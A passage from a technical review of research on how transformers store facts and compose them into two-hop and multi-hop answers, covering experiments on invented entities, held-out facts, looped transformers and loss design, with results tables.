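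The negative proofs in *ALPINE* and by Zhu and colleagues merge matrices that real transformers keep separate, so they may underestimate what real transformers can infer. But separate matrices are not enough, because *ALPINE*'s ordinary transformers had them and still failed to store unobserved connections. Noroozizadeh and colleagues add that when a map forms from edges alone, filling in missing entries can't easily explain it, because the training data already specifies the whole matrix.

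Path aggregation can also explain false associations if walks can follow edges backwards. A walk from Raul to Paris to Alice to Java supports the wrong conclusion in the same way.

### Grids and separate chains

Node embeddings are useful only if the graph's structure fits into the embedding space. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer transformers to predict whether a directed path leads from one node to another. In a grid graph, every edge raises one coordinate, so a path exists exactly when none of the target's coordinates is lower than the source's. For example, (1, 2) leads to (3, 2) but not to (3, 1). A model that learned the coordinates could answer every question with a few comparisons.

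The transformers were almost perfect on two-dimensional grids. On 100-node graphs, accuracy fell as the number of dimensions rose to five, and using a larger model helped little. Increasing the graph size to 400 nodes helped more.

Graphs made of separate chains were harder because no single ordering of the nodes works for all the chains. With ten chains, accuracy was about 60% for 50 nodes, 80% for 100 nodes, and close to 100% from 200 nodes upwards. The two lower figures are weak, since at least two-thirds of the test pairs were unconnected and a model that always answered "no" would have scored at least 67%. Larger models didn't improve accuracy on these graphs. Longer chains probably helped because each one provides more connected pairs to learn from, whereas a chain of five nodes has only ten.

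Roy and Saparov trained transformers on the correct answer for nearly every pair of nodes, near or distant, and withheld only a small test set. Their study therefore doesn't test whether a map forms from single edges. The results are better evidence about which graph shapes a transformer can represent simply.

The path-star results are compatible with this, even though those graphs had up to 10,000 branches, because the path-star task requires less information from the map. The model only has to find which of the root's neighbours is closest to the leaf. To answer yes or no about a path, it must also know the direction of the edges and how close two nodes must be for the answer to be yes.

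### Where a map and a path sum should differ

Since the dot product of two node embeddings can contain a sum over walks, geometry and path aggregation will often rank answers in the same order. Editing a fact should show which one a model uses. Suppose someone changes the stored fact about A's father after training. If the model infers A's grandfather by combining stored edges, its answer should change too. If it relies on the positions of the embeddings, it should keep giving the old grandfather until A's vector also changes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that geometric memory makes editing and unlearning harder, but they didn't test this.

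The two accounts also predict different mistakes. Path aggregation gives the same score to all entities that no valid rule reaches, however close they are in the graph. Under the geometric account, wrong answers should tend to be entities near the correct one, including some that no rule connects to the question. The accounts also differ in the training data they need. Geometry can form from separate facts, so it doesn't need the observed chains that one reading of path aggregation requires. But the path-star results suggest that it may need each fact in both directions.

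A simple map should be least reliable on details. In the chain a–b–c–d, the pattern 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 gives b a dot product of 0.5 with a but −0.25 with c, although both are b's direct neighbours. A dot product is also the same in both directions, so it can show that A and C are closely related but not which is the grandfather. The model needs other patterns or further layers to recover these details.

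Questions that name several relations are harder still. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometric memory for labelled facts. Each subject's vector is a sum of vectors for its attributes, one per relation, and a small feed-forward network picks out the attribute that the question asks for. The number of dimensions needed grows only in proportion to the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. When the researchers froze the trained feed-forward network and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded different facts, the model answered questions about these facts without retraining.

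With ten relations, each subject has ten answers one step away, 100 two steps away and 1,000 three steps away. If the subject's vector has to contain them all, its size grows exponentially with the number of steps. Ravfogel and colleagues construct an alternative, a lookup table with an entry for every subject and relation, which the model consults once per layer. They prove that a transformer answering without written steps needs one or the other when its vectors are small, although their bound is loose for vectors of intermediate size. The proof covers arbitrary facts, in which one relation can't be inferred from another. A regular graph such as a grid could need far less, because a few coordinates determine all of its distant relations.

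## Composition for entities never seen in a chain

If a language model uses every path in the graph, it should be able to answer two-hop questions even about people whose facts appear only separately in its training text. If it uses only the paths in that text, it should succeed only on people whose whole chains appear there. Karmim and colleagues tested both predictions, and the results fit neither well.

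### An experiment with 100,000 invented people

Each invented person has six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. The researchers divided the people into two groups of 50,000 and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's own group. The pretraining text contains biographies of everyone. It can also contain composed examples about one group, the exposed people, but never about the other, the held-out people.

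The researchers trained the smallest GPT-2 from random weights on this text, then fine-tuned it on one-hop and two-hop questions about three-quarters of the exposed people. They tested it on the remaining exposed people and on the held-out ones. A typical two-hop question asks for the birthday of someone's friend, and the model must answer without writing the friend's name.

Some composed examples name the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"), and others omit it ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"). The researchers also wrote both kinds as triples. When the bridge is named, the text lists Marcus Halloway, friend, Delia Crane, birth city and Ashford in that order, which is a two-step walk much like the ones Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues used for training. When the bridge is omitted, a single relation, "friend.birthcity", links Marcus Halloway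 to Ashford.

The nine formats are different mixtures of these examples and of single facts written as triples:

| Text added to the biographies | Exposed, two-hop | Exposed, two-hop, if both single facts are right | Held-out, one-hop | Held-out, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | – | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Single facts as triples | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Bridge omitted, sentences | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
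| Bridge named, sentences | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Bridge omitted, triples | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Bridge named, triples | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Omitted and named, triples | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Omitted and named, sentences | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Omitted and named, both styles | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Everything above | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

No format helped the model answer two-hop questions about held-out people. With biographies alone, it recalled 97% of their single facts but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions. Composed examples usually made up 70% of the training text, which left less room for biographies, so the model forgot some single facts. Forgetting doesn't explain the failure, because two-hop accuracy on held-out people was zero in all nine conditions even on questions for which the model knew both single facts.

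The scores in the first column are lenient because they count an answer as correct if its first token is correct. A model that guessed the month would get about one birthday in twelve right on this measure, so the scores of 0.08 probably reflect guessing.

### Why naming the bridge didn't help

The chains that name the bridge did no better on their own than biographies alone. This result is the hardest to reconcile with path aggregation, because these chains are the experiment's closest match to random walks.

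Next-token prediction is a likely explanation. After "Marcus Halloway's friend", the model can predict "Delia Crane" from one fact about Marcus. Delia's name is then already in the text when the model has to predict "Ashford", so it needs only one fact about her. It never has to combine the two facts in one forward pass. If the sentence leaves out her name, the model does have to combine them, as it does in the test.

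Karmim and colleagues also looked for the friend's name inside the network by applying the model's output matrix to the vector at the word "friend" after each layer, a technique called the logit lens. In the model trained on named-bridge sentences, the friend's name had a high probability, yet the model couldn't use it to answer the question. In the model trained on omitted-bridge triples, the friend's name was no more probable than a random name, although this model scored 0.79. The results were nearly the same for exposed and held-out people, so failure to produce the friend's name doesn't explain the held-out failures.

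However, the models trained on named bridges also did badly on the two-hop questions used to fine-tune them, scoring 0.08 for sentences and 0.37 for triples, while the model trained on omitted-bridge triples scored 0.98. The researchers fine-tuned only LoRA's small added matrices, which may have been too little to teach the named-bridge models the task. If so, their test scores are weak evidence about whether reading the paths helped. When the researchers updated all the weights of the model trained on biographies alone, it reached 0.99 on two-hop questions about exposed people, but its one-hop accuracy on held-out people fell to 0.01.

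The published accuracy on the fine-tuning questions is also inconsistent for omitted-bridge sentences. It is 0.75 in the main results but at most 0.37 in a table comparing LoRA settings. The corresponding figures for omitted-bridge triples are close, at 0.98 and 0.96, so the triples are the safer basis for comparing the formats.

### Composing facts or recalling them

The success of the omitted-bridge examples may not involve composition. The composed examples covered the exposed people in general, including those reserved for testing, so the pretraining text may already have stated the answers to the new test questions.

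The amount of text suggests that the omitted-bridge triples stated the two-hop facts directly. They added 67.8 million distinct tokens, or about 1,360 per exposed person. Each person has 16 two-hop facts, so there were about 85 tokens per fact, enough to state each one several times. The model could then store the birth city of Marcus's friend Delia as another attribute of Marcus and recall it without using anything it knows about Delia.

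Accuracy on three-hop questions supports this interpretation. It never exceeded 0.15 for the exposed people in the test, although the model had been trained on composed examples about them. The best model on two-hop questions also scored 0.83 on them but could name a person's friend only 60% of the time. These two figures may use different scoring rules, but a model that always identified the friend first should have trouble reaching 0.83.

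### What the results mean for path aggregation

| Result | If the model uses paths in the text | If the model uses paths in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out people fail | Expected | Unexpected, since their paths exist |
| Named-bridge chains don't help exposed people | Unexpected | Unexpected, since these people should succeed even without chains |
| Omitted-bridge examples help exposed people | Expected only if the text states the answer as a direct link | Unexpected, since the underlying facts are the same |

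The interpretation of the random-walk model that counts paths in the graph fits the results worst. The interpretation that counts only paths in the text correctly predicts the failures on held-out entities, but it also predicts success on chains that name the bridge entity, and those failed too. It could still be right if the fine-tuning caused the failures on the named-bridge chains.

These are two-hop questions, but the hypothesis was originally about completing a named relation, where several paths can support the same answer. In the friend task, only one path leads to the answer, and the model has to pick the right friend from tens of thousands of people. A model could therefore fail the friend task and still complete named relations.

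The omitted-bridge triples narrow this gap, because "friend.birthcity" is a named relation, like grandfatherOf. For exposed people, the training text states the two single facts and the direct link. The rule "friend, then birth city" never fails, so it should get a large positive weight. For a held-out person, only the direct link is missing, and a walk that follows the rule reaches the right city with probability 1. Path aggregation over the graph therefore predicts success, but accuracy was 0.01.

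This is indirect evidence about edge completion, because the researchers asked the questions in English and didn't test whether the model could complete the held-out triples in their original format. In the edge-completion experiments of Wang, Tan and colleagues, a test entity could appear in other triples that followed from a rule, so those experiments may not have tested any entity as isolated as Karmim's held-out people.

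### The second fact needs more exposure than the first

Because Karmim and colleagues held out whole people, their experiment can't show whether a model needs composed examples of the first fact in a chain, the second, or both. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) separated these cases in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* They used a graph of 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each and held out 5% of the 40,000 facts. The model saw the held-out facts only on their own, while 273,600 training questions combined the other facts. The entities in the held-out facts still appeared in composed questions through the rest of their facts.

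The model first memorised the training questions and then learned to answer new combinations of the facts in them. Much later, it could also answer questions whose first fact was held out, but it never learned to answer those whose second fact was held out.

In a further test, the researchers kept some facts out of the second position but used them freely in the first. The model still failed whenever one of these facts came second. It learned to use facts sooner if they had appeared more often in the second position. With three hops, only the first fact could be held out. A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also learned to handle held-out first facts, though its accuracy fluctuated.

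The first fact has an advantage because a composed question begins with the same tokens as the fact. In "Marcus, friend, birth city", the model processes "Marcus, friend" exactly as it would if the question ended there. This transfer still failed when half of the facts were held out, though it worked when 20% were.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* and found the same asymmetry. They attribute it to what the later layers learn from single facts.

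A simple way of learning from composed questions would also require the second fact to appear in some composed example. Suppose Marcus's friend and Nadia's enemy are the same person. Every question about Marcus's friend then has the same answer as the matching question about Nadia's enemy. A model that has learned that several of these answers match can infer the rest, so if it knows the birth city of Marcus's friend, it can give the birth city of Nadia's enemy. But some composed example must have stated that person's birth city.

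*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) formalises this kind of substitution. It defines the coverage of the training data as the set of questions that a learner can reach through substitution. In a task with 50 tokens, accuracy outside the coverage stayed at about 1 in 50, which is chance, however long the model trained. Inside the coverage, the model learned faster when more matches supported a substitution. The training data contained no single facts, so the model had no way to learn the answers outside the coverage. Models in the other experiments do know the single facts, so their inability to use them needs a different explanation.

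Ye's result predicts the failure on Karmim's held-out people, whose facts never appear second in a composed example. It also suggests that the model might succeed if a held-out person had an exposed friend, because only the first fact would then be new. Karmim's design excludes this case because friends always belong to the same group.

Training on the exposed people may not have done much to make the model learn composition either. On average, each person is one other person's friend and another's enemy, so each fact comes second in only about two different chains, compared with an average of 7.2 in Ye's data. Karmim and colleagues argue that making 70% of the text composed was generous, but much of that share comes from repeating the same chains. With so few chains per fact, memorising them may be easier than learning to combine facts, in which case the model would have no general skill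 to apply to held-out people.

### Single facts in the second position

Venuto and Venuto's *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (October 2026) found a way to make held-out facts compose, using a smaller graph of the same kind with 200 entities and 20 relations. A composed question has the form "head, first relation, second relation", and earlier work had found that the model identifies the bridge at the second token. Venuto and Venuto therefore added a copy of each single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front. This moves the fact's entity to the second position and its relation to the third, where the second half of a composed question would be.

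With these copies, accuracy on chains made entirely of held-out facts rose from near zero to complete. The training data still contained no composed question about these facts. The researchers then removed parts of the data to see which ones mattered:

- When only the held-out facts had shifted copies, the model failed on them.
- When all the other facts but only some of the held-out ones had copies, it partly succeeded.
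- When the data contained no composed questions at all, it failed even on combinations of ordinary facts.

The model therefore has to learn composition from some facts and see those facts in the same format as the held-out ones. Karmim and colleagues suggest that a person must appear in composed text before a model can answer two-hop questions about them. The placeholder result shows that this requirement doesn't hold for facts in general, although nobody has tried the method on entirely held-out entities.

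It is also unclear how the method would work with ordinary text. Biographies already place facts at many different positions, but this didn't help Karmim's models. On the full-size graph of 2,000 entities, held-out accuracy began to rise much later and hadn't reached 100% when training ended. Adding shifted copies of only some of the held-out facts didn't work there at all.

### Why longer chains need more data

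Suppose a model had to learn every chain separately. If $S$ entities can start a chain and every entity has $R$ outgoing relations, there are $S\times R$ one-hop questions. Each of these leads to an entity with $R$ further relations, so every extra hop multiplies the number by $R$:

$$N_k=S\,R^k.$$

In Karmim's data, only the friend and enemy relations lead to another person, so the number of questions per person doubles with each hop, from 8 to 16 to 32. With 20 relations that all lead to another entity, it grows 20-fold with each hop.

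*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* measured how much data a model needs as chains get longer. In the larger of its two datasets, 100 entities can start a chain and each has 20 relations. In the smaller one, 50 entities can start a chain and each has 10 relations. The table shows the smallest training set tested that gave accuracy above 80%. The researchers tried only one size for two hops.

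| Dataset | Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| Smaller | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| Smaller | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 16% |
| Larger | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Larger | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Larger | 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The data requirement grows exponentially, as the formula suggests, but more slowly than the number of chains. In the larger dataset, each additional hop multiplies the data requirement by 10 and the number of chains by 20. The models also answered nearly all the questions withheld from training, which would be impossible if they had learned each chain separately. Chang's theory gives a similar result for two-hop tasks. With $n$ tokens there are $n^3$ possible questions, but the number needed for training grows as $n$ to a power between 2 and 2.5.

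It is also not enough for each fact to appear in the right position. In the larger dataset, 2,000 facts are available at each hop, so with 20,000 training questions each fact appears about 10 times in each position, whether the questions have two hops or four. Yet accuracy was 99.9% with two hops and 2% with four, where guessing would give 1%.

The number of relation combinations seems to matter most. With only one relation allowed in each of the first two positions, a model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. This restriction cuts the number of possible four-hop questions from 16 million to 40,000, the same as for two hops. The required data rose rapidly as more relations were allowed.

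Exponential growth alone doesn't show that a model learns chains instead of rules, because the number of relation sequences, $R^k$, grows just as fast. The larger dataset has 160,000 four-hop sequences, so two million questions give 12.5 examples of each. Varying the number of starting entities while keeping the relations fixed would help to tell whether a model learns chains or relation sequences. The required data should grow in proportion to the number of entities if it learns chains, but depend much less on that number if it learns relation sequences. A model that had learned to follow one edge after another should need few or no examples of each new sequence.

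Training order also matters. A model that learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop ones needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Counting the 132,000 easier questions, it used almost nine times less data. Mixing the same easier questions in from the start didn't reduce the number of four-hop questions needed. With the staged approach, the data needed still grew with the number of hops, and models of up to about 770 million parameters showed the same growth.

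### Do small models understate transfer?

Most of these results come from small models trained on artificial text, which may make composition look harder than it is. In ordinary text, an entity appears in many more kinds of sentence than a held-out person does in a biography dataset. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that occur together in long documents could replace composed examples. They also ran each experiment only once. Held-out accuracy stayed at 0.01 as their model grew from 124 to 774 million parameters, but they didn't add composed text in this comparison.

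Balesni and colleagues found that the problem persisted in much larger models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the models on single facts about 693 invented couples and on two-hop questions about 450 of these. For the other 243 couples, the models recalled the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps their accuracy was no better than chance.

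The same models often succeeded when one of the two facts was real. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. This matches Ye's asymmetry, since the new fact comes first and the second probably appeared in many contexts in pretraining. A failure with two invented facts may therefore be weak evidence of how a model uses what it learned in pretraining.

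The models of Balesni and colleagues could also combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document. This supports the idea that models use paths they have seen in full, but it conflicts with Karmim's result for chains that name the bridge. Balesni's models were far larger and had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so they may have been better able to use such chains. Training Karmim's named-bridge models until they can answer their own fine-tuning questions, without losing the single facts, would show whether the results really conflict.

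## Limits set by architecture and training loss

A random-walk model has one table of transition probabilities and uses it for every step. The probability of a two-step walk from A to C is

$$\sum_B P_{AB}\,P_{BC},$$

so any fact that the model can use at the first step is also available at the second. A standard transformer has no such shared table. Its layers run once, in order, and each has its own parameters, so the second step can use only facts stored in the later layers. A closer description would be

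$$\sum_B P^{(1)}_{AB}\,P^{(2)}_{BC},$$

where training has to fill in the two tables separately. Gaps in the second table could explain why models in the previous section failed on people whose facts they knew.

### Two copies of each fact

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They built a graph of 40,000 facts, of a kind that Ye and colleagues later reused, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on two-hop questions that combine 38,000 of them. The remaining 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

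With 273,600 of these questions, the model had learned over 99% of its training data after about 14,000 steps, but it could answer at most 9.2% of new questions about the same facts. Its accuracy on them became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps, a delay in generalisation that researchers call grokking. On questions that combine two held-out facts, the model showed no progress after two million steps.

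The delay depended on the ratio of two-hop training questions to the single facts they use, which was 7.2 here. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed did not change the relative delay or the failure on held-out facts.

Wang, Yue and colleagues attribute this to how much the model has to store. It can memorise each two-hop answer separately, which takes 40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 entries. Or it can store each fact once in the lower layers and again in the upper layers, which takes at most 80,000. Weight decay favours the smaller solution. At a ratio of 18, memorising takes 724,000 entries while storing each fact twice still takes at most 80,000, so weight decay favours switching more strongly. Stronger weight decay also shortened the delay, as this explanation predicts.

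To find where each step happens, the researchers replaced internal vectors with vectors from other questions and measured how often the answer changed. In the trained model, the layers up to the fifth found the bridge entity, and the layers above it combined the bridge with the second relation. The bridge was already readable at layer 5 before the model could generalise, but its influence on the answer grew during the delay.

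Training pushes the upper layers to store a fact only if some training question uses it as the second step. No training question uses a held-out fact, so nothing pushes the upper layers to store it. This also explains why Ye and colleagues found that held-out facts work only as the first step. They also found that a model trained only on composed questions, without any single facts, still learned to answer new combinations, so composed questions alone are enough to get facts into the upper layers.

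Wang, Yue and colleagues found that the same kind of transformer succeeded on held-out facts when they trained it to compare two entities, for example by age. The two lookups in this task are independent, so the lower layers can do both at once from a single copy of the facts. The difficulty is therefore in using one fact to look up another, not in combining held-out facts in general.

### Filling the upper layers

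Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to add the missing facts. After ordinary training, they trained only the fifth layer and those above it on the held-out facts, using internal vectors for the entity and relation as input instead of words. This extra training included no two-hop questions, but it substantially improved accuracy on those whose second fact had been held out.

They describe the cause a little differently. When the prompt asks for a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A linear map reproduced this conversion almost perfectly but did much worse on two-hop questions. The two descriptions are compatible, because layers that only convert an answer don't need to store the fact behind it.

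A standard transformer can also fill its upper layers from ordinary training examples, if they have the right format. Venuto and Venuto trained an eight-layer transformer like GPT-2, with no shared layers, using placeholder copies. Its graph had 4,000 facts, 200 of them held out, and the ratio was 12.6. The model succeeded on held-out facts, which shows that the architecture alone doesn't make the second step impossible.

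It is less clear why the placeholders work. A placeholder sentence names its entity, so the lower layers could answer it without storing anything in the upper layers. Perhaps the copies of the other facts, which the method also needs, lead the model to process all placeholder sentences with the same upper layers it uses for two-hop questions. Venuto and Venuto did not trace where the model stored the facts, so this is a guess. They also tried a simpler method, in which the model learned to map each entity to itself and saw no two-hop questions. The model's accuracy on two-hop questions stayed at zero.

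### Running the same layers again

If the problem is that the two steps have separate tables, reusing the same layers for both should solve it. A looped transformer does this by feeding the output of its last layer back into its first. Wang, Yue and colleagues tried a version whose first four and last four layers shared parameters. At a ratio of 12.6, it learned to answer questions about held-out facts, though much more slowly than it learned to answer other new questions.

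Kohli and colleagues tested looping more fully on a graph of the same size, again with 273,600 two-hop training questions. Their four-layer model failed on held-out facts when its layers ran only once. It learned them after about 7,000 passes through the data with two loops, and after about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two loops and has twice as many layer parameters, stayed at zero accuracy on these facts.

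Measurements inside the eight-layer model suggest a second possible cause. For held-out questions, the bridge became readable only from about layer 7, leaving almost no layers for the second step. Wang, Yue and colleagues had found it at layer 5, early enough for that step. Looping would help whether the ordinary model lacks the second fact or computes the bridge too late, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right. The retraining experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues favours the first.

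Looping also helps with longer chains. In ordinary transformers, the number of layers needed grows linearly with the number of hops, according to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. Kohli and colleagues found that a four-layer model looped six times could learn chains of up to 13 hops, and one looped eight times could learn up to 16, so each hop took about two layers of computation. With extra loops at test time, the eight-loop model could answer questions with up to 24 hops, but too many loops made its accuracy fall again.

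In an earlier experiment that had seemed far more successful, models trained on up to 40 hops answered 80-hop questions. Kohli and colleagues found that these models were inferring the answer from the last few relations. In that graph, the same relation could lead from several entities to one, so walks from different starting points tended to merge. They then built a graph in which no relation leads from two entities to the same one, which keeps the walks apart.

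The best evidence that a looped transformer follows a path comes from Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*. In the models released by Kohli and colleagues, they found that the bridge entities became readable in the order of the chain. They then replaced the part of an internal vector that represented the current entity with the corresponding part from another question, and the later entities and the final answer changed accordingly.

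In a further test, the replacement came from a question that reached the same entity through a different relation and had the same relations still to follow. The model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases. This matches the defining property of a random walk, in which the next step depends on the current node and not on how the walker got there. But each question has only one path to its answer, so the result doesn't show whether the model adds up the probabilities of several paths.

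How early in its computation a model can recall a fact also depends on the loss. Massoli and colleagues trained looped models on biographies of invented people. When the loss covered only the output of the eighth and final loop, recall came close to its final level after about 3.8 loops with 20,000 people and 6.7 with 100,000. When it covered the output of every loop, with a separate readout for each, recall was almost complete after the first loop. A random-walk model has no such delay, but in a transformer, a late first step leaves less computation for the next step.

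### The form of the bridge

Sharing layers does not always enable a model to combine facts that it saw only individually in training. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used two graphs of 500 entities each, which had the same 50 relations but no entities in common. They trained on the single facts of both graphs and on 10,000 two-hop questions about the first, a ratio of only 2. A model with two loops answered 71.1% of new questions about the first graph but only 8.3% about the second.

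The model completed the first step, giving the correct bridge a probability of almost 1 after one loop in both graphs. But its internal vector for the bridge was quite different from the bridge's token embedding, with a cosine similarity of 0.33 in the first graph and 0.27 in the second. Single facts present each entity as its embedding, so the second loop received an input unlike those in single facts.

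Fu and colleagues then mixed the predicted bridge's embedding into the vector between the loops, without further training. Accuracy on the second graph rose to 25.9% with 10% of the embedding, and accuracy on both graphs approached 100% with about 50%. The model therefore already had the facts it needed, but the second loop could not use the bridge in the form it received.

Fu and colleagues' new design, DiscoLoop, makes this correction automatically. After each loop except the last, it turns the model's prediction at every position into a weighted average of token embeddings and adds the average to the internal vector. They report almost perfect accuracy on both graphs.

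The looped models of Kohli and colleagues succeeded without this correction. They were trained on more two-hop questions per fact, and their held-out facts involved entities that also appeared in other composed questions. In the second graph of Fu and colleagues, no entity served as a bridge in training.

### Training on every token

Wang, Yue and colleagues, Kohli and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues all used the answer-only loss. Zhang and Chen compared it with the loss on every token, using the same pair of graphs and writing the facts as sentences such as "a's mother's birthplace is c". Their training set had 10,000 single-fact sentences from both graphs and 10,000 two-hop sentences from the first.

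An eight-layer transformer, a looped transformer and DiscoLoop each correctly answered at most 1.2% of the two-hop questions about the second graph, whichever loss they used. With twice as many two-hop sentences and the answer-only loss, the looped model correctly answered every new question about the first graph but at most 7.2% of those about the second. This doesn't contradict the success of Kohli and colleagues, because the ratio was still only 4.

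DiscoLoop's failure conflicts with what Fu and colleagues reported. Zhang and Chen ran it 32 times with various settings, and it failed every time. The first loop had memorised the answers to the training questions, and DiscoLoop passed these answers to the second loop, which copied them. When Zhang and Chen removed the correction at the answer position only, two runs on Fu's original three- and four-token format reached 97% and 100%. The original paper doesn't specify the model size or training settings, so the reason for the discrepancy is unknown.

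Zhang and Chen then designed a family of looped models called Baton. Between the two loops, a Baton model turns its prediction of the bridge into a token embedding, as DiscoLoop does, but puts it in a separate slot that only later positions can read. There are three versions:

- Baton-H predicts the bridge with the same internal vector that predicts the next word.
- Baton-Q₀ predicts it with an additional vector that has no next-word target.
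- Baton-Q also uses an additional vector, but its slots are one position earlier. In a single-fact sentence, this lets the answer position read a slot that already contains the answer.

The table shows accuracy on the second graph, averaged over four to six runs. The peak is each run's highest average over 250 passes through the data, and the final level is the average over the last 500 of 3,000 passes.

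| Model | Answer only, peak | Answer only, final | Every token, peak | Every token, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Baton-Q | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Baton-Q₀ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

Two versions are almost perfect when trained only on the answer. With a loss on every token, one fails completely, while the other learns to answer most of the questions and then gets worse. Its peak accuracy averages 0.78 but varies widely between runs, with four peaking between 0.89 and 0.98 and two at about 0.5.

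### Three design conditions

To explain these results, Zhang and Chen propose three conditions under which a model can answer two-hop questions about held-out entities. They test each condition by changing one version of Baton.

| Condition | Change | Accuracy on the second graph |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps use the computation that answers single facts | Restored in Baton-H, trained on every token | Peak rises from 0.00 to 0.93 |
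| The bridge enters the second step as its token embedding | Broken in Baton-Q₀, trained on answers only | Peak falls from 1.00 to 0.02 |
| The answer position cannot read an answer from the first loop | Restored in Baton-Q, trained on answers only | Final level rises from 0.29 to 0.80 |

The ordinary eight-layer transformer violates the first condition because its two steps use different layers. Baton-H violates it only when the loss covers every token. In "a's mother's birthplace is c", Baton-H has to identify the mother at the second "'s", but the loss trains that position to predict the next word, "birthplace". Removing this one target let Baton-H reach an accuracy of 0.93, though this later fell to 0.06.

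In the second condition, Zhang and Chen passed on the internal vector instead of the embedding, and the model failed as they had predicted. It still identified the correct bridge for at least 99.9% of questions about the second graph but could answer almost none of them. Fu and colleagues also found that a readable bridge was not enough for a model to answer such questions.

The third condition concerns shortcuts. By the end of answer-only training, Baton-Q copied 98% to 100% of its single-fact answers about the second graph from the slot. It therefore stopped using the computation that turns an entity and a relation into an answer, which the second step of a two-hop question requires. For the first graph, the two-hop training sentences kept that computation in use.

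Zhang and Chen derived the conditions partly from the failures that the conditions are meant to explain, so the tests are stronger evidence than the fit to the original results. The second condition is not always necessary. The looped models of Kohli and colleagues succeeded with the bridge only as an internal vector, though they had more two-hop questions per fact. Zhang and Chen limit this part of their explanation to low ratios of two-hop questions to facts, like the ratios they used.

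### Why the accuracy falls

Baton-Q₀ meets all three conditions, so they can't explain why it gets worse when trained on every token. Zhang and Chen split the gradient of the loss into three parts to look for the cause.

After "a's mother's", the next word could be any of the mother's ten relations, but in training only about two of them follow. Let $p_{\text{train}}$ be their frequencies in the training text, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be a general forecast that treats all entities alike and gives each relation 1/10. If the model predicts $q$ and the sentence continues with the word $y$, the gradient for the logits is

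$$q-e_y=(q-p_{\text{ref}})+(p_{\text{ref}}-p_{\text{train}})+(p_{\text{train}}-e_y),$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for the observed word and 0 for the rest. The first part pulls the model towards the general forecast. The second makes it memorise which words happened to follow in the training text. The third is noise from seeing one example at a time, and it averages to zero.

Suppose the model already gives each relation a probability of 0.1. The phrase "a's mother's" appears twice in the training text, once before "birthplace" and once before "employer", and the current sentence is the one with "birthplace".

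| Next word | General forecast | Memorising | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| birthplace | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| employer | 0 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Each of the other eight | 0 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |

Training raises negative logits. The model's prediction is the best possible for an unfamiliar entity, but the loss still pushes it to memorise the two relations, which would reduce the loss on this word by $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ bits.

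Zhang and Chen could compute these distributions exactly because they had generated the text themselves. They removed parts of the gradient by changing the targets wherever the context doesn't determine the next word.

| Targets for Baton-Q₀ | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Observed words | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Training frequencies (no noise) | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| General forecast (no noise or memorising) | 0.93 | 0.58 |
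| General forecast, with no target for the second relation | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Answer only | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Removing the noise helped, but also removing the pressure to memorise gave no further improvement. Accuracy still fell without either, so neither is necessary for the decline. When the target was the general forecast, the decline came from training the model to predict the second relation ("birthplace" in the example). Adding only that target to answer-only training lowered final accuracy to 0.37. When the targets were the observed words, leaving out the second relation raised final accuracy only to 0.61, so predicting other words also contributes to the decline.

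At the end of training, the model still recalled every fact about the second graph, and in 17 of 18 runs it identified the bridge for at least 86% of the two-hop questions. Supplying the correct bridge raised accuracy by at most 0.18. The decline therefore happens mainly in the second step, but Zhang and Chen don't know how predicting a relation causes it. Changing the weight decay, learning rate or another optimiser setting did not reliably prevent the decline. With a different way of encoding word positions, accuracy fell to 0.82 even with answer-only training, which makes the difference between the losses less clear.

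### What the objective does not determine

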